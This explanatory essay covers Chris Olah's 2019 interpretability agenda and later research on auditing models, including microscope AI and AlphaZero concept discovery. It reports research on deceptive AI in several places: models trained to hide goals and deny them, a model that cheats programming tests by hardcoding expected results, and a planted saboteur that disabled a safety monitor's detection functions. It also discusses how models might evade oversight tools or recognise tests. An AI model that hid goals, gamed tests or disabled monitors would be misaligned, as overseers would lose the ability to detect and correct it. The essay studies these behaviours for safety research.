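# Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety, as Reported by Evan Hubinger in 2019, and the Idea of Microscope AI

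## The 2019 post and the change in machine learning that it argued for

Chris Olah is a machine learning researcher who studies what goes on inside neural networks and thinks this research could make advanced AI safer. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, wrote the first full account of Olah's reasons, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), after long exchanges with him. It appeared on 1 November 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to get AI systems to do what people intend. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

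A neural network is a large arithmetic function built from simple units, called neurons, whose connections have numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. People choose the training procedure and the network's layout (its architecture), but nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, and a list of a few billion weights doesn't explain them. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that no one knows how to write a program that classifies images, although people can train a network to do it.

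Interpretability is research that explains what a trained network computes by examining its internals. Hubinger also called it "transparency". Much of the work involves looking for features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve or a dog's head, and a circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. For example, Olah's team found that many image networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then merge the two into a detector that works for dogs facing either way.

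### Whose views these are

In 2019 Olah led the Clarity team, the interpretability group at OpenAI. He had spent four years at Google Brain, Google's deep learning lab, where he worked on DeepDream and other methods for turning a network's internal activity into pictures. He had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential early paper on accidents in machine learning, and helped found Distill, an online journal that ran from 2016 to 2021 and specialised in clear explanations with interactive diagrams. Hubinger's background was more theoretical. He had just finished an internship at OpenAI, as he explained in *What I’ll be doing at MIRI*, and was moving to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of aligning AI. MIRI (2019) introduced him to donors as a co-author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", a paper about trained models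 that end up pursuing goals of their own.

Hubinger began by warning that everything in the post was his interpretation of what Olah believed. Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". He credited whatever seemed new in the ideas to a loose circle of people around Distill. He wrote that the proposal to use models as microscopes owed a lot to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term "microscope AI". He added that some people in that circle would disagree with him about safety and strategy.

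LessWrong, the Alignment Forum's sister site, later included the post in its "Best of LessWrong 2019" selection. In the *2019 Review*, the vote that fed into such choices, 88 people judged 116 posts, and this one did not reach the top fifteen among the site's established users. Daniel Filan, who nominated it, thought that the safety community underrated its way of thinking. Another reviewer, orthonormal, found the content very valuable but was uneasy about explaining someone else's model after talking to them a lot as a genre, which came across as "weird intellectual ghostwriting". That is a fair worry about second-hand accounts in general, but Olah's endorsement removes most of it here, though he endorsed the description as a whole and did not check it line by line.

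Hubinger listed four uses for interpretability, in Olah's order of importance:

1. Audit a model before release, and start again if it has learned something dangerous.
2. Design models deliberately, from an understanding of why they work.
3. Train a model on how it reached its answer as well as on the answer.
4. Build "microscopes", models that people learn from by reading their internals, in place of agents that act in the world.

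A single lab could take up auditing on its own. Deliberate design is a bigger change, because Olah wanted most of the field to adopt it.

### Deliberate design

In 2019, researchers normally improved a model by trying various techniques and keeping whatever raised its score on a benchmark, a standard test. Olah wanted them to look inside the model they had just trained, find out why it succeeded and where it went wrong, and change the design accordingly. This should improve safety, because engineers who understand why a system works are much more likely to know when it will fail.

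He also hoped that what researchers find acceptable would change, and explained this with an analogy to bridges. Somebody who has only ever seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not realise that a bigger bridge could be dangerous. Once that person has watched an engineer analyse the loads on a structure, a bridge without such an analysis looks alarming. In machine learning it was normal to know nothing about a model's internals, so nobody noticed that this understanding was missing. If partial understanding became routine, the parts that nobody understood would stand out. This second benefit is the more robust of the two because it doesn't require complete understanding, but it does require researchers to be concerned when they see how much they don't understand.

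Olah envisioned a field in which a large share of researchers would gather information about existing models, for example by cataloguing the circuits that recur across networks. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, career incentives discouraged this work, because machine learning departments hired and promoted people for conference papers, and conferences mostly rewarded papers for beating the previous best score. A researcher who spent a year explaining an existing model had little to show a hiring committee. Olah's remedy was Distill, which he described as an adapter. It had the trappings of an academic journal, so that a visualisation or an explanation published there would count as a citable paper.

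Olah thought three things would draw existing machine learning researchers to interpretability. It needed much less computing power than training the largest models, so people outside the few rich labs could stay relevant. The field was young enough that good results were easy to find. It also resembled traditional science, which many researchers find motivating in itself.

Olah also looked for recruits in neuroscience and systems biology. Many researchers in those fields spend their careers tracing connections in animal brains or interactions among proteins. He expected their standards of evidence for claims about a circuit, their ability to spot recurring motifs, and their intuitions about which experiment to run next to transfer. He argued that they would find experiments far easier on artificial neural networks. A neuroscientist struggles to record from even a small fraction of a brain's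 cells, whereas anyone with a copy of a network can read every neuron and change any of them.

### Does understanding speed up AI?

A method that helps people build better models also helps them build powerful models sooner, which is a problem if safety research needs more time. Hubinger raised this objection himself. He answered on Olah's behalf that interpretability probably does speed up progress and that this is a real drawback, but that Olah was willing to bet that the benefits outweigh it.

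The bet rests on comparing design from understanding with automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network layouts and keeps those that score best. If design from understanding works better, AI advances faster, but the field also switches to deliberate design, which Olah expected to help safety significantly. If it works worse, nobody adopts it for performance, so it doesn't speed up AI, and interpretability still has other uses, such as auditing.

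Raemon, a LessWrong regular, was suspicious of this because it seemed so clever, and described a possible world in which it fails. Some understanding would be more dangerous than none if opaque methods could never reach general intelligence, but moderately well-understood designs could, without being reliable enough for anyone to align them.

Hubinger thought the scenario unlikely, since evolution produced general intelligence by blind search. He pictured many paths to AGI, some shorter and some easier to make safe, with interpretability adding more of the safer ones. If people will take the fastest path regardless, it is good if that path is one of the safer ones. Olah added that trial and error was so far ahead of interpretability as a way to advance AI that interpretability would help safety well before it sped up progress. He would have been more cautious about the whole argument if interpretability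 had already seemed to be accelerating AI.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought the reasoning was simple. In nearly every branch of engineering, people make useful things that do what they want by understanding the parts and deliberately putting them together, so Shah expected the first effect of understanding AI better to be AI that does what people want. Raemon's worry further assumes that there is a zone of capable but unsafe designs and that the field has not yet entered it, and Shah gives much less weight to effects that depend on longer chains of assumptions. Shah added that if the zone lies across the field's path, the field will reach it eventually anyway, and the sensible response would be to race through it or to work on understanding in secret. Shah conceded that this picture is a poor guide if AI improves in one sudden jump. Raemon still put moderate probability on the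 bad case.

Shah's reply shifts the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that the dangerous zone is empty. Olah's argument has the same gap because it doesn't distinguish understanding that improves performance from understanding that prevents failures. A researcher could easily learn enough to raise a score long before learning enough to rule out a catastrophe.

Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the thread, distinguished between understanding a particular trained model's weights and activations and understanding why a certain architecture and learning algorithm suit a task. He thought the first was great for safety, while the second did a lot for capabilities and little for safety. Byrnes expected the field to work out the theory of architectures by default, because researchers who had it would outperform those who searched blindly. He thought researchers might never learn to understand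 trained models unless people like Olah pushed for it.

If understanding models could be kept separate from designing them, safety researchers could study trained models without worrying that they were helping others build more capable ones. Olah doubted that the separation would hold, because many people expect progress on reading models to drive progress on designing them. A typical experiment gives the researcher only one or two bits of information: whether the error went up or down compared with a baseline. Reading the resulting model could give orders of magnitude more. His example was InceptionV1, an image classifier in which the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one specific place. A designer who wanted better perception of curvature might add neurons there. But he acknowledged that while his team was working this out, someone else had gotten much better results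 by adding layers at random and trying a dozen other tweaks.

He also provided the most awkward evidence in the thread. The year before, he had asked respected researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all of them wanted concrete steps for improving their models. He concluded that interpretability would grow quickly once it could offer such steps, and would then also start to help capabilities. The plan to reform the field and the risk of speeding up AI therefore both depend on interpretability helping researchers improve their models.

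### What happened next

Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and helped to start Anthropic, an AI company focused on large models and safety. Distill stopped publishing soon afterwards, in a hiatus that became indefinite. In *Distill Hiatus* (2021), which Olah and Cammarata helped to draft, the editors wrote that they no longer believed the journal worked as an adapter, because liberal-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared and conservative ones remained unmoved by a journal like theirs. They thought the real bottleneck was the labour and the rare mix of scientific and design skill that such articles need. Volunteer editors had sometimes spent more than fifty hours improving one submission, and several of them burned out. Filan had similarly complained, in a review of Hubinger's post, that the effort was still too high for the reward.

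Interpretability grew anyway. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace its development from Distill's articles through Olah's later work on circuits to research on language models. By mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many separate features, on models with billions of weights. People from about a dozen universities, as well as from companies and nonprofits, wrote the survey, which is some support for Olah's guess that people outside the richest labs would find a place in the field. Investors have also put $150 million into Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

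The habits of model builders have changed much less. Barez and colleagues write that people still do not understand how neural networks work. They call the field's common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". Some researchers build models to be interpretable from the start, but *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a January 2026 survey, reports that such models typically do worse than opaque ones on large and complex tasks. Olah expected neither the acceleration nor the shift to deliberate design if things turned out roughly this way.

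There are exceptions, and they are relevant to the dispute with Raemon and Byrnes. In 2019 Olah's best candidate for a capabilities success was a 2016 Distill article on checkerboard artifacts. Image-generating networks often left a faint checkerboard pattern in their pictures. The article traced the pattern to a layer that enlarges images by overlapping patches unevenly, and proposed a different layer. Olah found it striking that the fix did more to get models to do what people intend than to improve any traditional benchmark.

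*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (December 2022), by Fu and colleagues, is a clearer case of acceleration. It proposed a language model architecture called H3. Most language models rely on attention, which compares every word in a text with every other, so the computation grows as n², where n is the text's length. State-space models carry a running summary forward instead, and their computation grows only as n log n, but they were worse at language. An earlier Anthropic paper, with Olah among its authors, had described "induction heads", parts of a trained model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Fu and colleagues drew on that work to diagnose two weaknesses in state-space layers, which failed at recalling an earlier word and at comparing words across a text. They therefore added a short memory of recent words and a multiplication step that makes comparison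 possible. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) credits H3 as the first model to close most of the gap with attention.

Olah had told Byrnes to expect this kind of result, in which a finding about the inside of trained models leads to a better architecture. It is also a small example of what Raemon feared, because it improved efficiency and performance without requiring anyone to understand the resulting models well enough to make them safe. Its practical effect was limited, though, because H3 did not replace attention.

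The newer cases concern training more than architecture. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports "initial success" in using a model's internals to guide reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Some teams have used attention patterns to shape the rewards or to decide which of the model's attempts to sample. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to detect the model's uncertainty about whether a claim is true. They then used the probes' readings as rewards to reduce hallucinations, or confident falsehoods. A model that makes fewer things up is both more useful and easier to trust, so both sides of Olah's bet seem to hold in this case.

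Goodfire's "intentional design" programme is the closest successor to deliberate design. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the company's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, makes the same complaint as Olah about AI development in 2026. He says developers train a model, evaluate it, tweak the setup in ways they hope will work, and repeat. McGrath proposes looking at what each training example would teach the model and having the model learn only part of it. For example, training on many texts that solve simple sums in pirate talk improves the model's arithmetic but also teaches it to talk like a pirate. McGrath breaks the proposed change to the weights down into labelled features, so that a developer could accept the arithmetic and reject the pirate talk. Just deleting the pirate part fails because the model learns it another way, but he reports that other algorithms succeed.

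McGrath rejects designing networks by hand and wants to steer ordinary large-scale training, so the proposal fits the current field better than Olah's did. It is also a company's argument for its own product. McGrath says current techniques can shape relatively simple behaviours and rewire small circuits, and that any further progress depends on how well people can interpret the model.

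## Auditing a model before release and training it on how it reasons

According to Hubinger, Olah ranked auditing first among the uses of interpretability and thought of it as a mulligan, a golf term for replaying a bad shot without penalty. Before releasing a model, a developer uses every available interpretability tool to find out what it has learned. It may have learned a proxy, a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. For example, a model trained on users' ratings might have learned to flatter people instead of helping them. If the developer finds a dangerous proxy, they discard the model and train another. Olah also wanted developers to keep auditing as their models became more capable, so that they would not first discover a problem just before release.

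Hubinger attached the condition that the model must not be actively trying to deceive the tools. He was thinking of deceptive alignment, in which a model with other goals behaves well because people are training or testing it. To see why this matters, suppose that of 100 training runs, 80 would produce a sound model, 18 a model with a visible flaw, and 2 a model that hides its flaw from the tools. An audit that catches every visible flaw cuts the share of bad models from 20% of all models to about 2.4% of those that pass. That is a large gain, but the remaining bad models all hide their flaws, and repeating the training and audit does not remove them. The developer also has to change something between attempts, since the same data and procedure may well produce the same flaw again.

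To measure progress, Olah's team played an "auditing game". One researcher altered an image classifier, perhaps so that it labelled any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague who received only the altered network then had to work out exactly what had changed, using interpretability tools and without looking at any images that the network got wrong. An auditor might trace the connections that feed the "rifle" output and notice that the dog and cat detectors contribute to it. The ban on looking at errors matters because somebody who tries enough pictures could find one with both animals by luck, and Olah wanted methods that find problems reliably. He hoped that success against a deliberate opponent would carry over to real alignment problems.

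In a review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan asked how well the auditors had done since then. The most informative results are from 2025 onwards, when researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere played the auditing game with language models under looser rules.

### The game with language models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, including Hubinger, gave a language model a goal and trained it to keep that goal secret. The goal was a form of reward hacking, or getting high scores in training in ways the designers did not intend. Four teams of human auditors then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found the goal, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The result is encouraging, but the sample is very small and hard to enlarge, because expert auditors are scarce and a team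 that has learned the answer can't repeat the exercise.

AI auditors don't have this problem, since researchers can restart them from the same point as often as they like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an investigator agent could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its internal features. In one investigation, the agent found signs in those features that a model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. On the model that Marks and colleagues had built, a single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability and searching the training data were key to finding the goal. The researchers had also used this auditing game while developing the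 agent, so it may succeed less often on other models.

AuditBench covers many more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from fictional documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. They report that the document-trained models confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after the stronger of its two forms. An AI investigator tried 16 times to identify each model's hidden behaviour with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

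The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tools, which did not look inside the model, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a second AI system to write many varied prompts for questioning the model in unusual ways, such as making it continue a raw text or write the user's side of a conversation.

Tools that read or altered the model's internals did less well, and their value depended on how the model was trained. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points, partly because the investigator followed misleading readings instead of asking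 questions that would have worked.

Reading the internals did help with some behaviours. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts through conversation. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance gave it a subject to ask about, and with the best prompting tools it succeeded in 15. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test results. The autoencoder picked out features about competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use such tools well.

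These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's earlier finding that interpretability was key. A likely explanation is that Marks and colleagues' model inspired AuditBench's document-trained models, the ones on which internal tools helped. Questioning also has limits. In a game run by Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

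The answer to Filan is therefore mixed, because auditors now find many planted flaws, but under easier rules than those of 2019. Both AI investigators could question the model, and much of their success came from doing so. The results provide little evidence about whether anyone could win Olah's version of the game, with interpretability tools alone, on a large language model.

### Audits before release

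Anthropic audits its models before releasing them, and has cited audits of models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 as evidence that those models are unlikely to sabotage the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), again including Hubinger, used a blind game to test whether such an audit would detect a saboteur. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent put the models through about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to study the results.

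The auditor identified all five models correctly. One of the saboteurs had been asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, and "fixed" it by making its detection functions return nothing. The automated agent on its own flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence was lost in summaries and averages over thousands of transcripts. The human found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result holds under much the same condition as Olah's mulligan. The audit also examined only the models' behaviour, not their internals.

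Interpretability supplements this kind of testing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the safety report released with the model, includes a section on the model's internals that covers large-scale monitoring of internal activity on transcripts from reinforcement learning. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the methods, describes a sparse autoencoder whose features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and a technique for estimating which features affected the model's behaviour.

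A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test looks the same from outside as one that always behaves well, so it is hard to tell them apart by questioning. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic looks in the model's activations for signs that it has recognised a test without saying so, then suppresses those signals to see whether its behaviour changes. This addresses part of the gap in Hubinger's condition, but only if the researchers have found the right signals. The outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also has a section on the model's internals.

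Anthropic treats a clean audit as evidence but not proof. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company gives the alignment assessment as one of four grounds for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It acknowledges, as a limitation of its case, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A month later, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

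### Models that hide from the tools

Ben Pace, who helped run the Alignment Forum, doubted that a little more transparency brings a little more security. In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, he accepted that understanding helps people build useful systems, but he thought AI differed from other engineering because a faulty system may work against its makers. He imagined a bridge that looks for weaknesses in its own structure and hides them until it can bring itself down all at once.

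Pace's main example was a prison whose staff give prisoners jobs around the site. If the guards start watching one office block, they can reward good work there and punish plotting. They get more useful work out of the prisoners, but anyone who was planning a tunnel from that block now digs it from the next one. Similarly, a tool that detects only some kinds of harmful reasoning leaves a capable adversary free to use the others. Developers can already see every weight in their networks, but how deeply they understand those weights matters, because partial understanding may only change where the harmful reasoning takes place.

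Rohin Shah replied that developers should avoid creating a powerful adversary. Interpretability can help them notice harmful goals while a model is still too weak to fight back and nothing is working hard to defeat the tools. They would still need a very low failure rate, since a flaw they miss could develop into an adversary that is hard to correct. Shah thought this was a more reasonable target than security against a system far more powerful than its makers. His reply, too, assumed that AI would progress gradually.

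Shah's reply is a convincing argument for auditing early and often, which fits Olah's wish for continual auditing. But current tools are far from a very low failure rate. Even with the best tool in AuditBench, the investigator missed the planted behaviour in 42% of attempts, and those models were not planning to evade anyone.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, was more pessimistic in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), arguing that auditing for deception is infeasible. In auditing games since then, auditors have found goals that researchers had trained models to conceal, which is evidence against the broadest version of his claim. Auditing may still be infeasible for a model that works out for itself what to hide and when, since such a model is much harder to audit than one that has learned to deny one particular habit.

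It is also hard to know whether a method for detecting deception works. Testing one requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field doesn't yet have them. A model that makes a false statement, for instance, may be lying, mistaken or playing a part.

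Researchers know what to look for when they plant a behaviour in a model, but planted behaviours may be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. This is because fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of the network. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own. Until better examples exist, developers can't use a high score on planted cases to judge how much to trust a clean result on a new model.

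### Feedback on the process

Olah's list also includes process feedback, which uses interpretability during training as part of the model's reward or penalty. Hubinger reported that Olah compared this to teachers asking students to show their work. A student can get the right answer by a bad method, and a teacher who marks only answers won't correct it. Likewise, a model may do well on every training example for a reason that fails elsewhere, and people who rate only its outputs will see nothing to correct. Hubinger thought the approach could be especially useful with an amplified overseer, a human judge helped by AI systems, because training would reward the model for being understandable to that overseer.

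Olah's team was working on a related technique called model diffing, which compares two networks and describes their differences in terms of concepts instead of raw weights. Applied to successive snapshots of one model, it would let an overseer see what each stage of training changed. Later work gives this idea some support. Minder and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the model. Diffing needs an earlier version of the model, which the auditor in the 2019 game did not have.

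The post warned that process feedback might produce a model that only looks transparent. Training reinforces whatever changes raise the score, and a score based on what a tool detects can rise because the model reasons better or because its internals have changed in a way that misleads the tool. The model doesn't have to intend this. Shah, summarising Pace's argument, similarly said that using transparency tools in training selects for models whose harmful reasoning the tools can't detect. A developer who trains a model against a tool can therefore no longer rely on that tool as an independent check. Unless developers keep some tools out of training, process feedback can weaken auditing, the use that Olah ranked higher.

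Wei Dai, another commenter on the post, had a more basic complaint, that combining machine learning with translating a network into readable code and giving feedback on its process amounts to "programming by nudging". Dai asked why this would be better than starting with random code and modifying it a little at a time until it became an AI. Dai also wondered whether Olah was assuming future methods that learn from far fewer examples, so that people could give less feedback. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, answered Dai's other questions but not this one.

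*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's work on hallucinations, suggests a different answer, which is to automate the nudging. The researchers had a larger model with web search check factual claims made by Gemma 3 12B, a small language model from Google, and grade its attempts to fix the false ones. They then trained probes to predict those judgements. Scoring an attempt with a probe costs about a ninetieth as much as using the larger model. When a probe indicates a claim is probably false, the system asks Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes score the response, and that score feeds into the reward.

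During training, the probes that set the reward run on the activations of the original Gemma, not those of the copy being trained. The copy therefore can't raise its score just by changing its internals, although it could still learn to write text that the probes score wrongly. This protects against part of the danger the post described, but it also makes the method a looser form of process feedback, because the reward depends on how the original model represents an answer rather than on how the copy arrived at it.

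The trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original, with no loss on standard benchmarks. That figure is for the complete system, in which the probes keep checking the model's text after training and choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Of the 58 percentage points, 35 come from inserting corrections into the text as the model writes, which makes its later claims more accurate, and 13 come from the corrections themselves. Only 10 come from the model making fewer false claims to begin with. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% in the original Gemma with no new training, so about half of the improvement did not require using internal features as rewards.

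## Microscope AI: learning from a model by reading its internals

Olah thought it odd that AI safety researchers warned about races to the bottom and yet accepted that somebody had to build agents. With microscope AI, people would instead train a model to predict data, study its internals to find out what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, restated the proposal in two steps:

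1. Train a predictive model on data that people want to understand, and use interpretability tools to check that the model isn't performing any optimisation, meaning a search for whatever best achieves some goal.
2. Use the tools to find out what the model learned about the data, and let that guide human decisions.

Olah explained the idea with Google Translate. Someone who types in a sentence and reads the translation is using it as an oracle, or tool AI, which is valuable for its answers. The microscope version would be an interface to everything the network has learned about languages, and a linguist could learn from it without translating anything.

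The idea is older than the 2019 post. Hubinger quoted an earlier essay in which Olah compared a neural network to a telescope. Seeing how a telescope magnifies the night sky teaches people something about the telescope, but much more about the stars. Olah concluded that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". He added that a scratch on the lens is easy to see, and that most of what people learn about networks in this way comes from unexpected behaviour. Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had discussed similar ideas in a Distill article on using AI to augment human thinking.

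### Why a microscope might be safer

A commenter, Ofer, asked whether the proposal assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning are more dangerous than models trained to predict. Olah said yes, because agents can go wrong in many more ways. He also endorsed an explanation by another commenter, Gurkenglas, of how microscopes differ from oracles. People have to give an oracle some incentive to produce useful answers, whereas a microscope builds an internal model of whatever they show it, which they then read.

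Ofer replied that a microscope needs training too. If training rewards a model for guessing the next word of a text, the model has an incentive to give useful answers in much the same sense as an oracle. On this view, a microscope differs from an oracle only in how people use it after training, so they should still use only safe training procedures and not train arbitrarily capable models. This is a good objection to the idea that microscopes are inherently safe, because reading a model instead of running it removes the dangers of its outputs but not those of creating it.

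Gurkenglas thought that people could limit the remaining danger by telling the model almost nothing. It could learn to play an abstract game that requires general intelligence, and since it would know nothing about humanity, it couldn't tailor an attack to human weaknesses. Steven Byrnes answered that this might be safer but would make the model much less useful because, for example, it wouldn't understand the cause of Alzheimer's disease.

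Byrnes argued that a microscope is safe for a different reason, which is that the model doesn't predict the consequences of its own outputs. A system that never predicts how people will react to its outputs can't be trying to manipulate them. An agent can't work this way, because it has to predict the effects of its actions, as a robot vacuum has to predict what its motors will do. An oracle can work this way, but only if its designers build it to. Byrnes suggested building the interface separately from the training objective, and thought interpretability tools were as good an interface as any.

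Byrnes did not know whether there is a safe way to train such a model. He had once half-joked about training one under encryption in an underground bunker, then cutting the power and digging it up to inspect it. Even then, an ambitious misaligned system could have left booby traps on its hard drive for the people inspecting it.

In 2020 Hubinger set a stricter condition, that the model should perform no optimisation at all. Such a model would have no goals, so nobody would need to work out whether its goals were good. But it may be impossible to separate knowing about the world from optimising. A model that can identify the best action for a person in a given situation probably has to search for that action. For instance, a model that predicts a chess champion's next move has to work out which moves are good. A pure world model would have to refuse such questions, answer them without searching,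 or handle them in some other way that people could show to be safe.

Even if the distinction makes sense in theory, the tools have to detect optimisation before the model becomes able to hide it. Hubinger also cited an argument by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, that a perfect predictor might contain deceptive optimisers. That argument concerns a theoretical limit that no real computer can reach, so Hubinger left open whether the problem would arise in practice.

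Byrnes's condition is easier to meet than Hubinger's, because a model could search for good chess moves without evaluating how its own outputs affect people. But checking either condition requires tools that can show something is absent from a whole network, and current auditing tools miss many flaws that researchers have planted.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. It would fail Hubinger's condition because it searches for winning moves, but it is still a good test of whether people can learn something new from a network's internals.

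The first results were discouraging. A study led by McGrath, who later joined Goodfire, found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, but it mostly looked for concepts that people already had. In a review of the 2019 post, Daniel Filan wrote that Go programs had similarly changed how people evaluate corner openings and review their games, but that players had learned from the programs' moves and estimated chances of winning. He knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside the programs, and couldn't tell whether this was for lack of trying.

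In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a version of which later appeared in PNAS, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, represented by a vector v. To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, disagreed about the best move.

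In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. If a(t) is the network's activity t moves into the preferred line and b(t) is its activity at the same point in an inferior line, the researchers looked for a vector v, representing a concept, such that v · a(t) ≥ v · b(t) at every step. This means the preferred line always contains at least as much of the concept. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. Among the vectors that met these conditions, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total absolute value, which tends to set irrelevant entries to zero. When they tested the method on labelled concepts, the conditions also held for 92% of new examples of standard strategic themes, and for about 76% of concepts from the chess engine Stockfish.

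This produced many candidates, and two filters removed most of them:

- **Teachability.** An early version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same moves as the final one, trained on positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers then tested it on new positions and compared it with a copy trained on random ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** The researchers recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the AlphaZero set. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

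The novelty filter compares the concept only with what strong players do, so an idea they know but rarely play could pass.

The grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave then tested the surviving concepts. Each was given three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

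| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle AlphaZero moved its bishop to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3. The pawn on h6 exposes Black's king, which makes it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster called the provocation "clever". This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of the four new ones afterwards.

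All four players improved, but they solved few puzzles. The percentages imply that three players had 12 puzzles per phase and the fourth had 16, and that the fourth improved by only one puzzle. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The later puzzles may have been easier, and the players may have learned only that AlphaZero often plays strange moves. A second group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have helped to test these explanations. Schut and colleagues ran that comparison for the AI student but not for the humans. Kramnik had also co-written the earlier AlphaZero study, so he already knew AlphaZero's style.

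The grandmasters saw positions and moves, much as Go players do, rather than concept vectors. The network's internals only determined which positions they saw. The study is therefore modest evidence that reading a network's internals can help people find what is worth learning from it, but it doesn't show that people can get the knowledge directly from those internals.

### Discoveries in physics and medicine

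In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons alone. When they reduced a network's internal activity to its most important directions, they found those numbers arranged along a helix. Position along its axis tracked the total number of particles, which determines the largest term in the liquid-drop formula, a 1930s model that treats the nucleus as a drop of fluid. Other parts of the activity resembled corrections from the later shell model. Physicists already knew all of this. The team also used the network's features to derive a formula that outperformed the liquid-drop formula but was harder to interpret.

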